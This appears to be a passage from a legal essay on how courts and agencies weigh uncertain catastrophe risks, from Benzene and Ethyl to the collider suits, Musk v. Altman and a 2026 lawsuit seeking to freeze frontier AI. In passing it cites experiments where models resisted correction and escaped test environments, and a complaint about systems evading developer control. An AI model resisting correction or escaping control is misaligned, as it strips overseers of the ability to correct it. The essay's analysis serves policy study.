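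The lawyer's arithmetic is correct if the list of causes is complete, but the list is often incomplete. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a submarine sank the ship, a 10 per cent chance that a known type of wear did, and a 60 per cent chance that the cause was something nobody has thought of. The submarine is three times as likely as the wear, but it probably didn't sink the ship. In *Nulty* the list was short and the judge had examined it thoroughly, so the Court of Appeal upheld his finding, but it rejected the idea that the law required him to make that finding.

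Toulson went further, saying that the chance of a future event may be expressed as a percentage, but that it is wrong to give a past event a probability of 25 per cent, because it either happened or didn't. Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* argues in response that the Bayesian view is based on giving probabilities to past events whose outcome we don't know. If someone tosses a coin and covers it, you can still sensibly give heads a probability of one half.

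Tribe had rejected the same distinction in 1971, when he discussed a 1915 case from New York's highest court. The court had excluded a mathematician's evidence that a forged document had almost certainly come from the defendant's typewriter, partly because the forgery was a past event. Tribe replied that people turn to probabilities when they lack better evidence, which is more common with future events but also happens with past ones. He was right about the logic, and Toulson's rule is a better description of how English courts divide up their work than of what probability can measure.

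Under that division, a claimant who shows that a past fact is 51 per cent likely can recover in full, while one who reaches only 49 per cent gets nothing. In *Hotson v East Berkshire*, which Toulson cited, a boy injured his hip in a fall and a hospital failed to treat it promptly. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of his damages for losing a 25 per cent chance of avoiding permanent harm. The House of Lords overturned the award in 1987. *McGregor on Damages* (2009) quotes Lord Mackay's reasoning that the fall was the sole cause of the harm, so the boy had no chance left to lose when he reached hospital.

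Courts use percentages much more freely when they value future losses. If an injury costs someone a 30 per cent chance of a promotion worth £100,000, a court can award her £30,000. According to *Kevin Lillington v Ministry of Defence*, a claimant must first prove that she suffered harm, but a court can then value financial losses that depend on future events as lost chances. 11KBW's *Loss of a chance* explains that the UK Supreme Court applied a related rule in 2019, under which claimants must prove on the balance of probabilities what they themselves would have done, while courts treat what other people would have done as a matter of chance.

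An AI catastrophe is a future event, so *Nulty* does not support the view that a percentage for it is meaningless. But Toulson's example of an acceptable percentage was the increased risk of lung cancer among smokers, which comes from data on large numbers of people. And courts value lost chances only after a claimant has proved that the defendant wronged her. A regulator who restricts a company because of a forecast has no such data and has not proved that the company wronged anyone.

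### Which objections apply to regulators

The objection to unsupported numbers applies to regulators in almost the same way. The Supreme Court of California quoted a New Mexico decision that excluded odds based on estimates nobody had shown to be valid. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to p(doom). The prosecutor also multiplied the probabilities of traits that tended to occur together as if they were independent. Nate Silver made the same kind of mistake with Trump's nomination, and a regulator who used Tokson's step-by-step method could repeat it.

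Regulators can avoid false precision more easily than jurors can, because an agency can work with a range of probabilities. In the earlier example of compulsory testing, it doesn't matter much whether an expert puts the probability at 8 per cent or 12 per cent.

Regulators are at least as likely as jurors to leave out what they can't count. Tribe warned that people who design trial procedures can also give too much weight to whatever is easiest to measure. An agency would repeat the palm-print mistake if it carefully surveyed experts about the probability of catastrophe but guessed how much of the risk its rule would remove. It would also count the same evidence twice if it added the experts' estimates to the research behind them.

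Unexplained numbers can mislead officials too. At the trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army officer accused of treason in the 1890s, prosecution witnesses used elaborate calculations to attribute a document to him. Lawyers on both sides said they had not understood a word, but a historian of the affair thought the judges were impressed anyway. Experts later showed that the calculations were nonsense. An agency has more time than a jury and can hire statisticians, and Tribe accepted that a skilled professional body might overcome such problems. But statisticians can't check a figure such as "10 per cent" unless the forecasters explain how they reached it.

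The objections about individual guilt mostly do not apply to a rule requiring AI developers to test their models. Tribe excluded from his objections cases about the likely effects of a process, which are what an agency studies when it considers such a rule. The rule involves no accusation, so the presumption of innocence does not apply. Convicting someone despite a 5 per cent chance that he is innocent risks punishing him for something he didn't do, whereas requiring tests despite the same chance that they are unnecessary risks wasting companies' time and money. That waste matters, but it doesn't imply that the companies did anything wrong. Unlike the rodeo spectator, who may be held liable even though he paid, developers of harmless models would be in the same position as careful drivers who must obey a speed limit.

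The argument about incentives partly applies to regulation. If an agency restricts every developer equally based on a general estimate of the danger, a company gains nothing by being careful. An if-then rule avoids this problem when its restrictions depend on tests of the company's own model and on the company's safeguards.

The protections of a trial matter again when the agency enforces its rule. To fine a company for skipping a test, the agency has to prove that this particular company skipped it. Showing that most companies skip their tests would not be enough, just as showing that most spectators at a rodeo didn't pay would not prove that a particular spectator didn't.

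## What courts allow regulators to do about uncertain risks

An agency that writes a general rule faces a different test from one that fines a particular company. Companies can ask for judicial review of the rule, in which judges check that the agency stayed within its powers and gave adequate reasons, but don't decide for themselves whether the danger is real. American courts usually ask whether the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious", though some laws also require "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion. Judges worked out much of the law on uncertain risks in disputes over pollution, workplace chemicals and nuclear power.

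### Acting before anyone is harmed

*Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), decided by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, concerned an iron-ore plant on the Minnesota shore of Lake Superior. It was mainly a lawsuit against the company by the federal government, three states and environmental groups to stop the plant's pollution. Every day the plant flushed about 67,000 tons of crushed rock into the lake, and it also released dust into the air. Both contained asbestos-like fibres, and Duluth and other towns got their drinking water from the lake. Workers who breathed asbestos had higher rates of cancer, but nobody had shown that swallowing the fibres in water made anyone ill. After a trial with more than 100 witnesses, the judge ordered the plant to close at once.

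The appeals court agreed that the pollution had to stop, although nobody had shown any harm to public health. The water pollution law covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the judges decided that this included potential harm. They were satisfied with an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". A Duluth resident suing the company over her own cancer would have faced a much higher standard of proof. She would have had to show that the fibres probably caused it.

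However, the Eighth Circuit overturned the immediate closure because the probability of harm from the water was low, while closing a plant with more than 3,000 employees would certainly do damage. The company was also offering to spend $243 million to dump the waste on land and filter the air. The judges gave it a reasonable time to do so, but demanded faster action on the dust because the evidence of harm from breathing asbestos was stronger. They criticised the trial judge for finding that the plant "substantially" endangered people, because the word measured neither the probability of harm nor its consequences.

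A year later, the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to an agency's rule in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). This federal appeals court in Washington hears many challenges to national regulations. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". It ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years. EPA couldn't isolate the harm done by exhaust fumes, because people also took in lead from food, paint and dust. The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm.

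The court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines "probability and severity", so a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large risk of a lesser one. This is close to the expected-loss test. But Wright added in a footnote that the principle has "reasonable limits". He cited an earlier case in which the court had let the nuclear regulator give only minimal attention to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so improbable. A vast loss could not make up for a negligible probability, though Wright didn't say how low a probability must be to count as negligible.

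Ethyl, one of the manufacturers, also argued that communities knew from experience that plagues and hurricanes did damage but had no such experience with lead from exhausts. Wright replied that a lack of past disasters doesn't make an unprecedented threat harmless. His reply also answers the claim that a regulator can never act on AI without a record of past catastrophes. But EPA had an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because doctors already knew that lead poisons people, and the doubt was about how much of it came from cars.

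The D.C. Circuit let EPA draw conclusions from trends, preliminary data, theoretical projections and relationships that scientists suspected but had not fully confirmed, but not from "hunches or wild guesses". Although the law allowed EPA to act on uncertain evidence, the agency won by only one vote. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought EPA's reasoning failed even if the majority was right about the law. EPA had dismissed a study of seven cities for ignoring differences in diet, then relied on other studies with the same flaw. Wilkey called the result "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance".

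### Predictions and excuses

The Supreme Court went further in protecting agencies' predictions in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, although no permanent storage site existed. The commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainties. The Court upheld the assumption and said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

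In that case, the court deferred to an optimistic prediction. An agency that examined the evidence and found the danger from AI negligible could claim the same deference as one that found it serious. Judicial review therefore does little to settle which of two reasonable agencies is right.

However, an agency that is legally required to make a decision can't refuse just because a risk is uncertain. EPA had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly citing doubts about climate science. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA therefore had to decide whether they endangered the public, unless it stated that the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgement. Remaining doubts about some features of climate change did not excuse it from deciding.

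In Massachusetts v. EPA, the Supreme Court enforced a duty that Congress had already created, which was to set standards once EPA judged that a pollutant from cars was dangerous. The court didn't order EPA to find a danger. If no law imposes a similar duty for AI, campaigners can't use this ruling to make an agency act, however alarming the experts' estimates are.

### The significant-risk test

The U.S. Supreme Court set the best-known limit on regulating uncertain risks in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the *Benzene* case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had not found that it did so at 10 parts per million. The agency's policy was to presume that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance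 was safe unless industry could prove otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet.

Five justices voted to strike down the new limit, though not all for the same reasons. The law allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned in the main opinion that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since people accept some risk whenever they drive a car. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it.

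Stevens said the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and gave two examples. If the odds were one in a billion that someone would die of cancer from drinking chlorinated water, the risk clearly could not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times larger than the first, and Stevens left it to the agency to draw a line between them.

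OSHA might have passed this test if it had tried. Industry witnesses had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of at most about 1 in 2,000 per worker, half of Stevens's one in a thousand. But OSHA refused to rely on the calculation, saying that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely and that it therefore had to choose the most protective level. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule because OSHA had not made the necessary finding, and expressed no opinion on whether the evidence could have supported one.

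In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk. The harm itself can be less likely than that. For example, an agency meets the burden if it has good evidence of a 60 per cent chance that a chemical kills at least one in every thousand workers exposed to it, even though almost all of those workers will be unharmed.

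Stevens also held that the agency didn't need anything close to scientific certainty. It could interpret the data using cautious assumptions, and so risk "error on the side of overprotection", provided that reputable scientific thinking supported those assumptions. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests for workers whose exposure was below the legal limit, and use the results to check whether the limit was low enough. Testing and reporting duties for AI companies could serve the same purpose.

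He was warier of regulating just because some experts were concerned. Under the government's theory, he wrote, testimony that a substance probably causes cancer would justify sweeping regulation "no matter how many experts testified that they regarded the risk as insignificant". Scientists had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected causes of cancer, so OSHA could have imposed enormous costs for little benefit. Agreement among AI experts that the risk of catastrophe is "not zero" would be just as unhelpful in deciding which rules are worth having.

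A federal appeals court in New Orleans was stricter still in *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). The commission had banned a foam insulation that released formaldehyde, and its estimate of the cancer risk relied heavily on one experiment with about 240 rats. Many of its formaldehyde measurements came from homes whose residents had complained, so they didn't represent homes in general. The judges struck down the ban because these data could not support such a precise estimate. They were right about that, but an imprecise estimate can still justify a ban if even the lowest plausible risk is high enough to warrant one.

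### Nuclear disasters of unknown probability

Nuclear regulators have had to consider disasters that have never happened. Two of the leading cases on this arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as licensing a nuclear plant, but doesn't require them to reach a particular decision.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), residents challenged plans to store used nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The commission had refused to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site, partly because nobody could quantify the chance of one. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this did not justify the refusal. An agency can study how an attack might happen and what damage it might do without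 quantifying its probability, and the commission was already doing such work to improve security at nuclear plants.

In 2009, another appeals court declined to follow that ruling, reasoning that the terrorists would cause the damage and that the commission's licence was too remote a cause to require a study. AI companies could make a similar argument about criminals who misuse their models, but it would be much weaker if a model did harm without anyone's instructions.

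In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the commission's conclusion that used fuel could safely stay at reactor sites for decades after the reactors closed. The court said the commission had to examine both the probability and the consequences of a fire in the pools where plants keep the fuel. It could skip the consequences only if the probability was effectively zero.

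These two rulings required only studies, so they offer little guidance on when an agency may restrict a company. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in cases under this Act, which might make similar challenges harder to win today. Still, the reasoning applies well to AI. If a law required an agency to study the dangers of advanced AI, the lack of a reliable probability would be a poor reason to leave out the worst danger.

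### The European rule

The European Union's courts allow regulators to act against a risk before it is proven, but require scientific evidence of the risk. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers were adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. EU governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related antibiotics useless. They banned virginiamycin in feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence didn't justify a ban.

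The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It said authorities may act before scientists have fully shown that a risk is real or how serious it is. They may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture, or insist on zero risk. They must obtain a scientific assessment and show that the data available at the time adequately support their concern. They can reject their scientific advisers' conclusions, but only if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

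This rule is more demanding than maximin, which needs no evidence about how likely the worst case is. European authorities must explain scientifically how the harm could come about, but unlike regulators under the *Benzene* test, they don't have to decide that the risk is probably significant. The concern about virginiamycin had a known mechanism. Bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another, and researchers had found some evidence of this happening with this antibiotic.

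### Who decides what a law means

When the D.C. Circuit upheld the cuts in leaded petrol, it said that EPA's reading of "will endanger" deserved great deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), however, the US Supreme Court overruled a doctrine under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges must now work out the best interpretation themselves. They can still defer to an agency's scientific predictions, and Congress can still give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate".

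The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. An agency that tried to license advanced AI under an old product safety law would probably face this objection before the court considered its evidence.

After *Massachusetts v. EPA*, EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases from vehicles endangered the public. The D.C. Circuit upheld this "endangerment finding" in 2012 and rejected the argument that EPA had to specify a numerical level of risk. EPA withdrew the finding in February 2026, along with every greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles that depended on it. According to EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet on the decision, the Clean Air Act does not allow the agency to set vehicle standards to address global climate change.

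EPA could reach this conclusion without showing that the climate was safe. Its draft had offered new scientific findings as an alternative reason, but the final rule expressly declined to make them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). On EPA's reading of the Act, the evidence about climate change is legally irrelevant. Farber, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Ballotpedia, thinks this is a questionable basis for an environmental agency to abandon such a large problem.

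EPA also argues that its vehicle standards are futile because they cannot materially affect global climate change. In the expected-loss test, this is a claim that *r*, the share of the risk a measure removes, is close to zero. In July, a coalition of states, cities and environmental groups complained that EPA had changed its futility analysis between the draft and the final rule, using undisclosed data and methods. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes the complaint and dismisses it as trivial. By June, environmental and public health groups had accused EPA of failing to follow proper procedures (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

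The case was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Steven Jones, 2026). Since the main arguments concern EPA's powers, its procedures and the futility of its standards, the judges could decide the case without saying anything new about how much evidence of danger an agency needs.

### An AI rule supported only by a survey

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets an agency restrict AI models that "will endanger public safety". The agency surveys 1,000 AI researchers, and 300 reply. Their median estimate is a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. The agency cites only this figure to justify banning companies from training very large models without a licence. A developer asks a court to strike down the rule.

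This law's wording resembles that in the leaded petrol case, so the agency wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe is probable. If the judges trusted the figure, a 5 per cent chance of extinction would easily count as a danger. But the D.C. Circuit ruled out "wild guesses", and the developer's lawyers would quote Geoffrey Hinton, who has used almost the same words to describe estimates like these.

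EPA had also counted scientists' opinions when it restricted lead. It reported that independent scientists who commented favoured the rule by about two to one, but admitted that most supportive comments offered testimony and no new evidence. EPA also had laboratory experiments and comparisons of lead in people's blood with lead in the air. It cited the support of most unaffiliated scientists for its theory that children were swallowing lead dust from exhausts. The court's majority declined to decide whether that theory could have justified the rule without the other evidence.

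The AI agency would therefore need to publish the reasons behind the researchers' estimates. Its record might include experiments in which models resisted correction, incidents in which they escaped from test environments, and an explanation of how such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe as models improve. It would also have to address contrary evidence. If it dismissed a survey of sceptics for its low response rate, it would have to account for the 700 researchers who did not answer its own survey. Alongside that record, the agency's survey could help to show that the concern is widespread among experts.

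Five per cent is 50 times the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. But the *Benzene* test also requires the agency to show that the risk is probably significant, and a median estimate can't show this by itself. Half the respondents gave a figure of 5 per cent or more, but the agency couldn't treat this as a 50 per cent chance that the true risk is that high without assuming that each respondent is equally likely to be right. It would do better to set a lower threshold for significance, such as one in a thousand, and present evidence that the risk is probably above it.

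A more serious gap in the survey is that nobody asked the researchers how much licensing would reduce the risk, so the agency has no evidence for the second part of the test. It could use cautious assumptions to interpret incomplete data, but it has no data on this point. The developer could argue that the rule is futile because training would move abroad, much as EPA now argues that its own vehicle standards are futile.

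Judges who followed *Gulf South* would also object to the sample. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about it, just as people with formaldehyde problems were more likely to complain. A European court would probably call the risk hypothetical unless the agency had also obtained a scientific assessment. If the evidence were barely strong enough, the agency would be wise to follow *Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl*, where weak evidence led to gradual changes instead of an immediate shutdown. Compulsory testing with time to comply would be easier to defend than a ban.

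The survey would be more useful to people who wanted the agency to act. If the law required the agency to regulate dangerous models, they could cite *Massachusetts v. EPA* and demand a reasoned answer to the researchers' concerns. If the law required only a study, the survey would probably be enough to stop the agency from leaving extinction out of it.

The same survey could lead to a completely different legal result if Congress chose different words. Every row of the table except the first uses wording from American environmental and workplace laws.

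| What the law says | What the agency has to show | Is the survey enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove a model safe before release | Little, because developers carry the burden | The agency may not need it |
| The model "will endanger" the public | A significant danger, judged by probability and severity together | Probably not |
| The rule is "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety | A significant risk that the rule would reduce | No |
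| The model poses an "imminent and substantial endangerment" | A more certain and more immediate danger | No |
| The model has an "adverse effect" on the public | Actual harm | No |

The last wording could not help prevent extinction, since it lets the agency act only after the harm has occurred. The D.C. Circuit read "adverse effect" this way in the Clean Air Act's provision on listing air pollutants, and Congress rewrote that provision in 1977 to cover dangers that EPA could reasonably anticipate. The first wording takes the opposite approach. Stevens noted in *Benzene* that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove that a toxic substance was safe. Because Congress had not done so for workplaces, he inferred that OSHA had the burden of proof.

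Congress could also write the licensing requirement into a statute. The agency could then enforce it without first finding that AI is dangerous. American courts demand very little evidence from legislators who regulate ordinary business activity, so a survey that could not support an agency's rule might be enough to support the same rule in a statute.

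## Lawsuits that turn on expert predictions of disaster

People who fear an AI catastrophe can ask a judge to stop AI companies without waiting for Congress or an agency to act. These plaintiffs don't get the deference that judges show to an agency's predictions, and they have to prove their case, usually with expert witnesses. The judge must decide whether an expert's prediction is sound enough to hear, and whether the predicted harm justifies an order against the defendant.

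### When courts admit predictions

Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to expert testimony. The US Supreme Court interpreted the rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. No published study of people had shown that the drug caused birth defects, so the families' experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments and a new analysis of earlier data. The lower courts excluded their evidence because scientists didn't generally accept the methods behind it.

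The Supreme Court held that general acceptance isn't essential. The judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable and relevant to the dispute. She can ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method produces errors and how widely scientists accept it. In 1995 an appeals court applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again.

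In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice injected with huge doses developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court said a judge may exclude an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning the expert's own word.

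Some judges still admitted poorly supported opinions and left jurors to decide how much weight to give them. A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made clear that the party calling an expert must first show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on enough facts and properly applies a reliable method. The probability of the harm itself can be well below 50 percent, as under the *Benzene* test.

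An AI researcher could probably meet this standard when describing experiments in which models resisted correction. If she added that the chance of extinction was 10 per cent, the judge would ask how she got from the experiments to that number. Nobody knows the error rate of such forecasts. If she could only say that 10 per cent was her considered judgement, the judge would have good reason under *Joiner* to exclude the figure and admit the rest of her testimony.

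Courts have accepted much worse predictions. In Texas, jurors could sentence a murderer to death only if they found it probable that he would commit more violence. At Thomas Barefoot's sentencing, two psychiatrists who had never examined him said he would, and one put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that about two in three long-term predictions of violence by psychiatrists were wrong. The Court allowed the testimony anyway in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), and Texas executed Barefoot the next year. The Court reasoned that psychiatrists were not always wrong and that the defence could cross-examine them and call its own experts.

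The two rulings don't formally conflict, because *Daubert* interpreted a federal rule of evidence and *Barefoot* decided only what the Constitution forbids. Still, it is hard to defend a system that is stricter about evidence in a claim for money than in a decision to execute someone. With a record like the one the association described, a well-calibrated psychiatrist would have put the chance of future violence at about one in three. Cross-examination could have exposed the false certainty, but only if jurors trusted the statistics more than the doctor in front of them.

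### Musk v. Altman

In 2026 a federal judge in California had to decide whether jurors could hear an expert's views on human extinction caused by AI. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he and Altman co-founded into a for-profit business. Musk's lawyers wanted to call Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

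At a hearing before the trial, OpenAI tried to block Russell's testimony, Local News Matters reported. Its lawyer said Russell had put the existential risk from human-level or better AI at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. That adds up to 10 to 26 per cent over the decade. The lawyer argued that Russell had no scientific basis for the figure and that it might make jurors fear for their own families. Musk's lawyers cited industry leaders' estimates as evidence that the risk existed, but didn't offer their own figure. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably let Russell testify, but agreed to look at the extinction evidence again.

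On 30 April, during the trial, she barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe. Her reasons, as quoted in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), were mostly about relevance. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold one some day. Whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose did not depend on how likely AI was to kill people.

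Reliability may have played some part in her ruling. The judge said Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", which implies that she doubted others. But her reported remarks don't assess how he reached his estimate of 1 to 3 per cent, so the ruling offers little guidance for a case that is mainly about the danger of AI.

Musk had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone" when he explained why he helped start OpenAI. His testimony raised a different question from Russell's, because a fear can explain what someone did even if it is unfounded. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the jury decided on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. He said he would appeal.

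### Stopping a danger in advance

Courts can forbid an activity before it hurts anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), an Illinois village sued to close a toxic-waste landfill that a company ran, with a state permit, above an abandoned coal mine. The village's experts said the mine might collapse and the chemicals might leak or explode. The company's experts disagreed. The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because it was "highly probable" that the site would cause substantial injury.

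Justice Ryan agreed with the result but wrote separately that the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a court should require. Judge Wright had reasoned similarly about leaded petrol. Under Ryan's approach, a judge could stop an activity that had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

The landfill case was much easier than a case about AI would be, though. The waste was already in the ground, experts could study the mine beneath it, and the court found that the site was already a nuisance. The company could also have buried its waste somewhere safer. An order to stop developing AI would cost far more, and judges would have much less physical evidence to examine.

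Federal courts are stricter about preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders made before a trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whether naval sonar harmed whales, the Supreme Court said a party seeking one must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Read literally, this rule would prevent a judge from temporarily stopping an activity with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction.

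### The collider lawsuits

People have already asked judges to prevent a global catastrophe. The Large Hadron Collider, a 17-mile ring under the French-Swiss border, smashes particles together at very high energies. Before it started, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that might grow and swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, is immune from legal action in both countries, so opponents had to sue someone else.

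Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii for not properly studying the environmental risks of the Large Hadron Collider. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and didn't control the collider. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, finding that the feared destruction of the Earth could not be attributed to the department's failure to write an environmental study. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe. People who sue AI companies in California, where most of the leading developers are based, don't face this jurisdictional obstacle.

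In February 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court refused to hear a German citizen's complaint that her government should use its position in CERN to stop the experiments there. It held that she had to explain coherently how the damage could happen, however large the feared disaster, and that a general distrust of physics wasn't enough. Otherwise, the judges said, people could block any research by inventing a suitable warning.

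This is a good legal answer to Pascal's wager, because it requires an explanation of how the disaster would happen before anyone multiplies a probability by a loss. It also distinguishes the collider from AI, since the complainant's fears contradicted established physics, whereas people worried about AI can point to misbehaviour in existing models and to many experts who share their concern. They still have to explain how that misbehaviour would lead to catastrophe.

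*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) asked what a judge should do if a lawsuit like this reached a full hearing. Johnson, a law professor, included intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to the next one. He argued that ordinary expert evidence works badly here because every potential witness has a personal stake. Physicists who defend the collider may be protecting their careers, and those who oppose it may be afraid of dying. CERN's experiments officially involved nearly 9,000 physicists, so a judge would struggle to find a qualified outsider.

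Johnson proposed that judges assess the people and procedures behind a safety claim, which they can do without mastering the physics. They would look for weak theory, mistakes in the scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias or outside influence. Physicists had changed their reasons for thinking the collider safe. At first they thought such machines couldn't make black holes. When new theories suggested that the collider might, they argued that the black holes would evaporate. By 2008 they were also relying on the survival of dense stars called white dwarfs, which cosmic rays would have destroyed long ago if such black holes were dangerous.

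A judge might take these changes as a sign that the theory was shaky or that physicists took new objections seriously. She can therefore use Johnson's questions to decide where to be suspicious, but not to judge how large the risk is. The questions would be useful in an AI case, where many expert witnesses either work for AI companies or campaign against them. In a later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson criticised courts for treating risk as a set of probabilities that experts can calculate, and insisted that judges can and must evaluate uncertain risks themselves.

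### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

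The vertical bar means "given". In the example, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula is therefore one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's own estimate, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives are at stake. Scientists can also choose a bad theory, or apply a good one to a model that leaves out something important. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software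 used imperial units and another used metric.

A second argument for safety helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, so both are flawed only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when the arguments are flawed, the risk this adds falls from one in a million with one argument to one in a billion with two. The white dwarf argument was valuable because it didn't depend on black holes evaporating.

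A judge could use the formula to reject a company's claim that a calculated risk of one in a billion is enough to decide the case, but not to show that the risk is high, because the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is flawed is also a guess. If she put that chance at one in a billion too, the total risk would stay at one in a billion. A plaintiff who wants a higher figure has to explain how the disaster could happen, as the German judges required.

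The formula matters less for estimates like Hubinger's 10 per cent, which a one in 1,000 chance of error would barely change, but it does affect very high estimates. If the argument behind Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it were, the overall figure drops to about 90 per cent.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order stopping the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from independently carrying out or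 directing research on more capable AI.

The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to: letting AI improve itself, developing human-level or superhuman AI, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The groups also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Public nuisance, the old legal claim that the Wilsonville residents used against the landfill, covers activities that unreasonably interfere with public health, safety or comfort.

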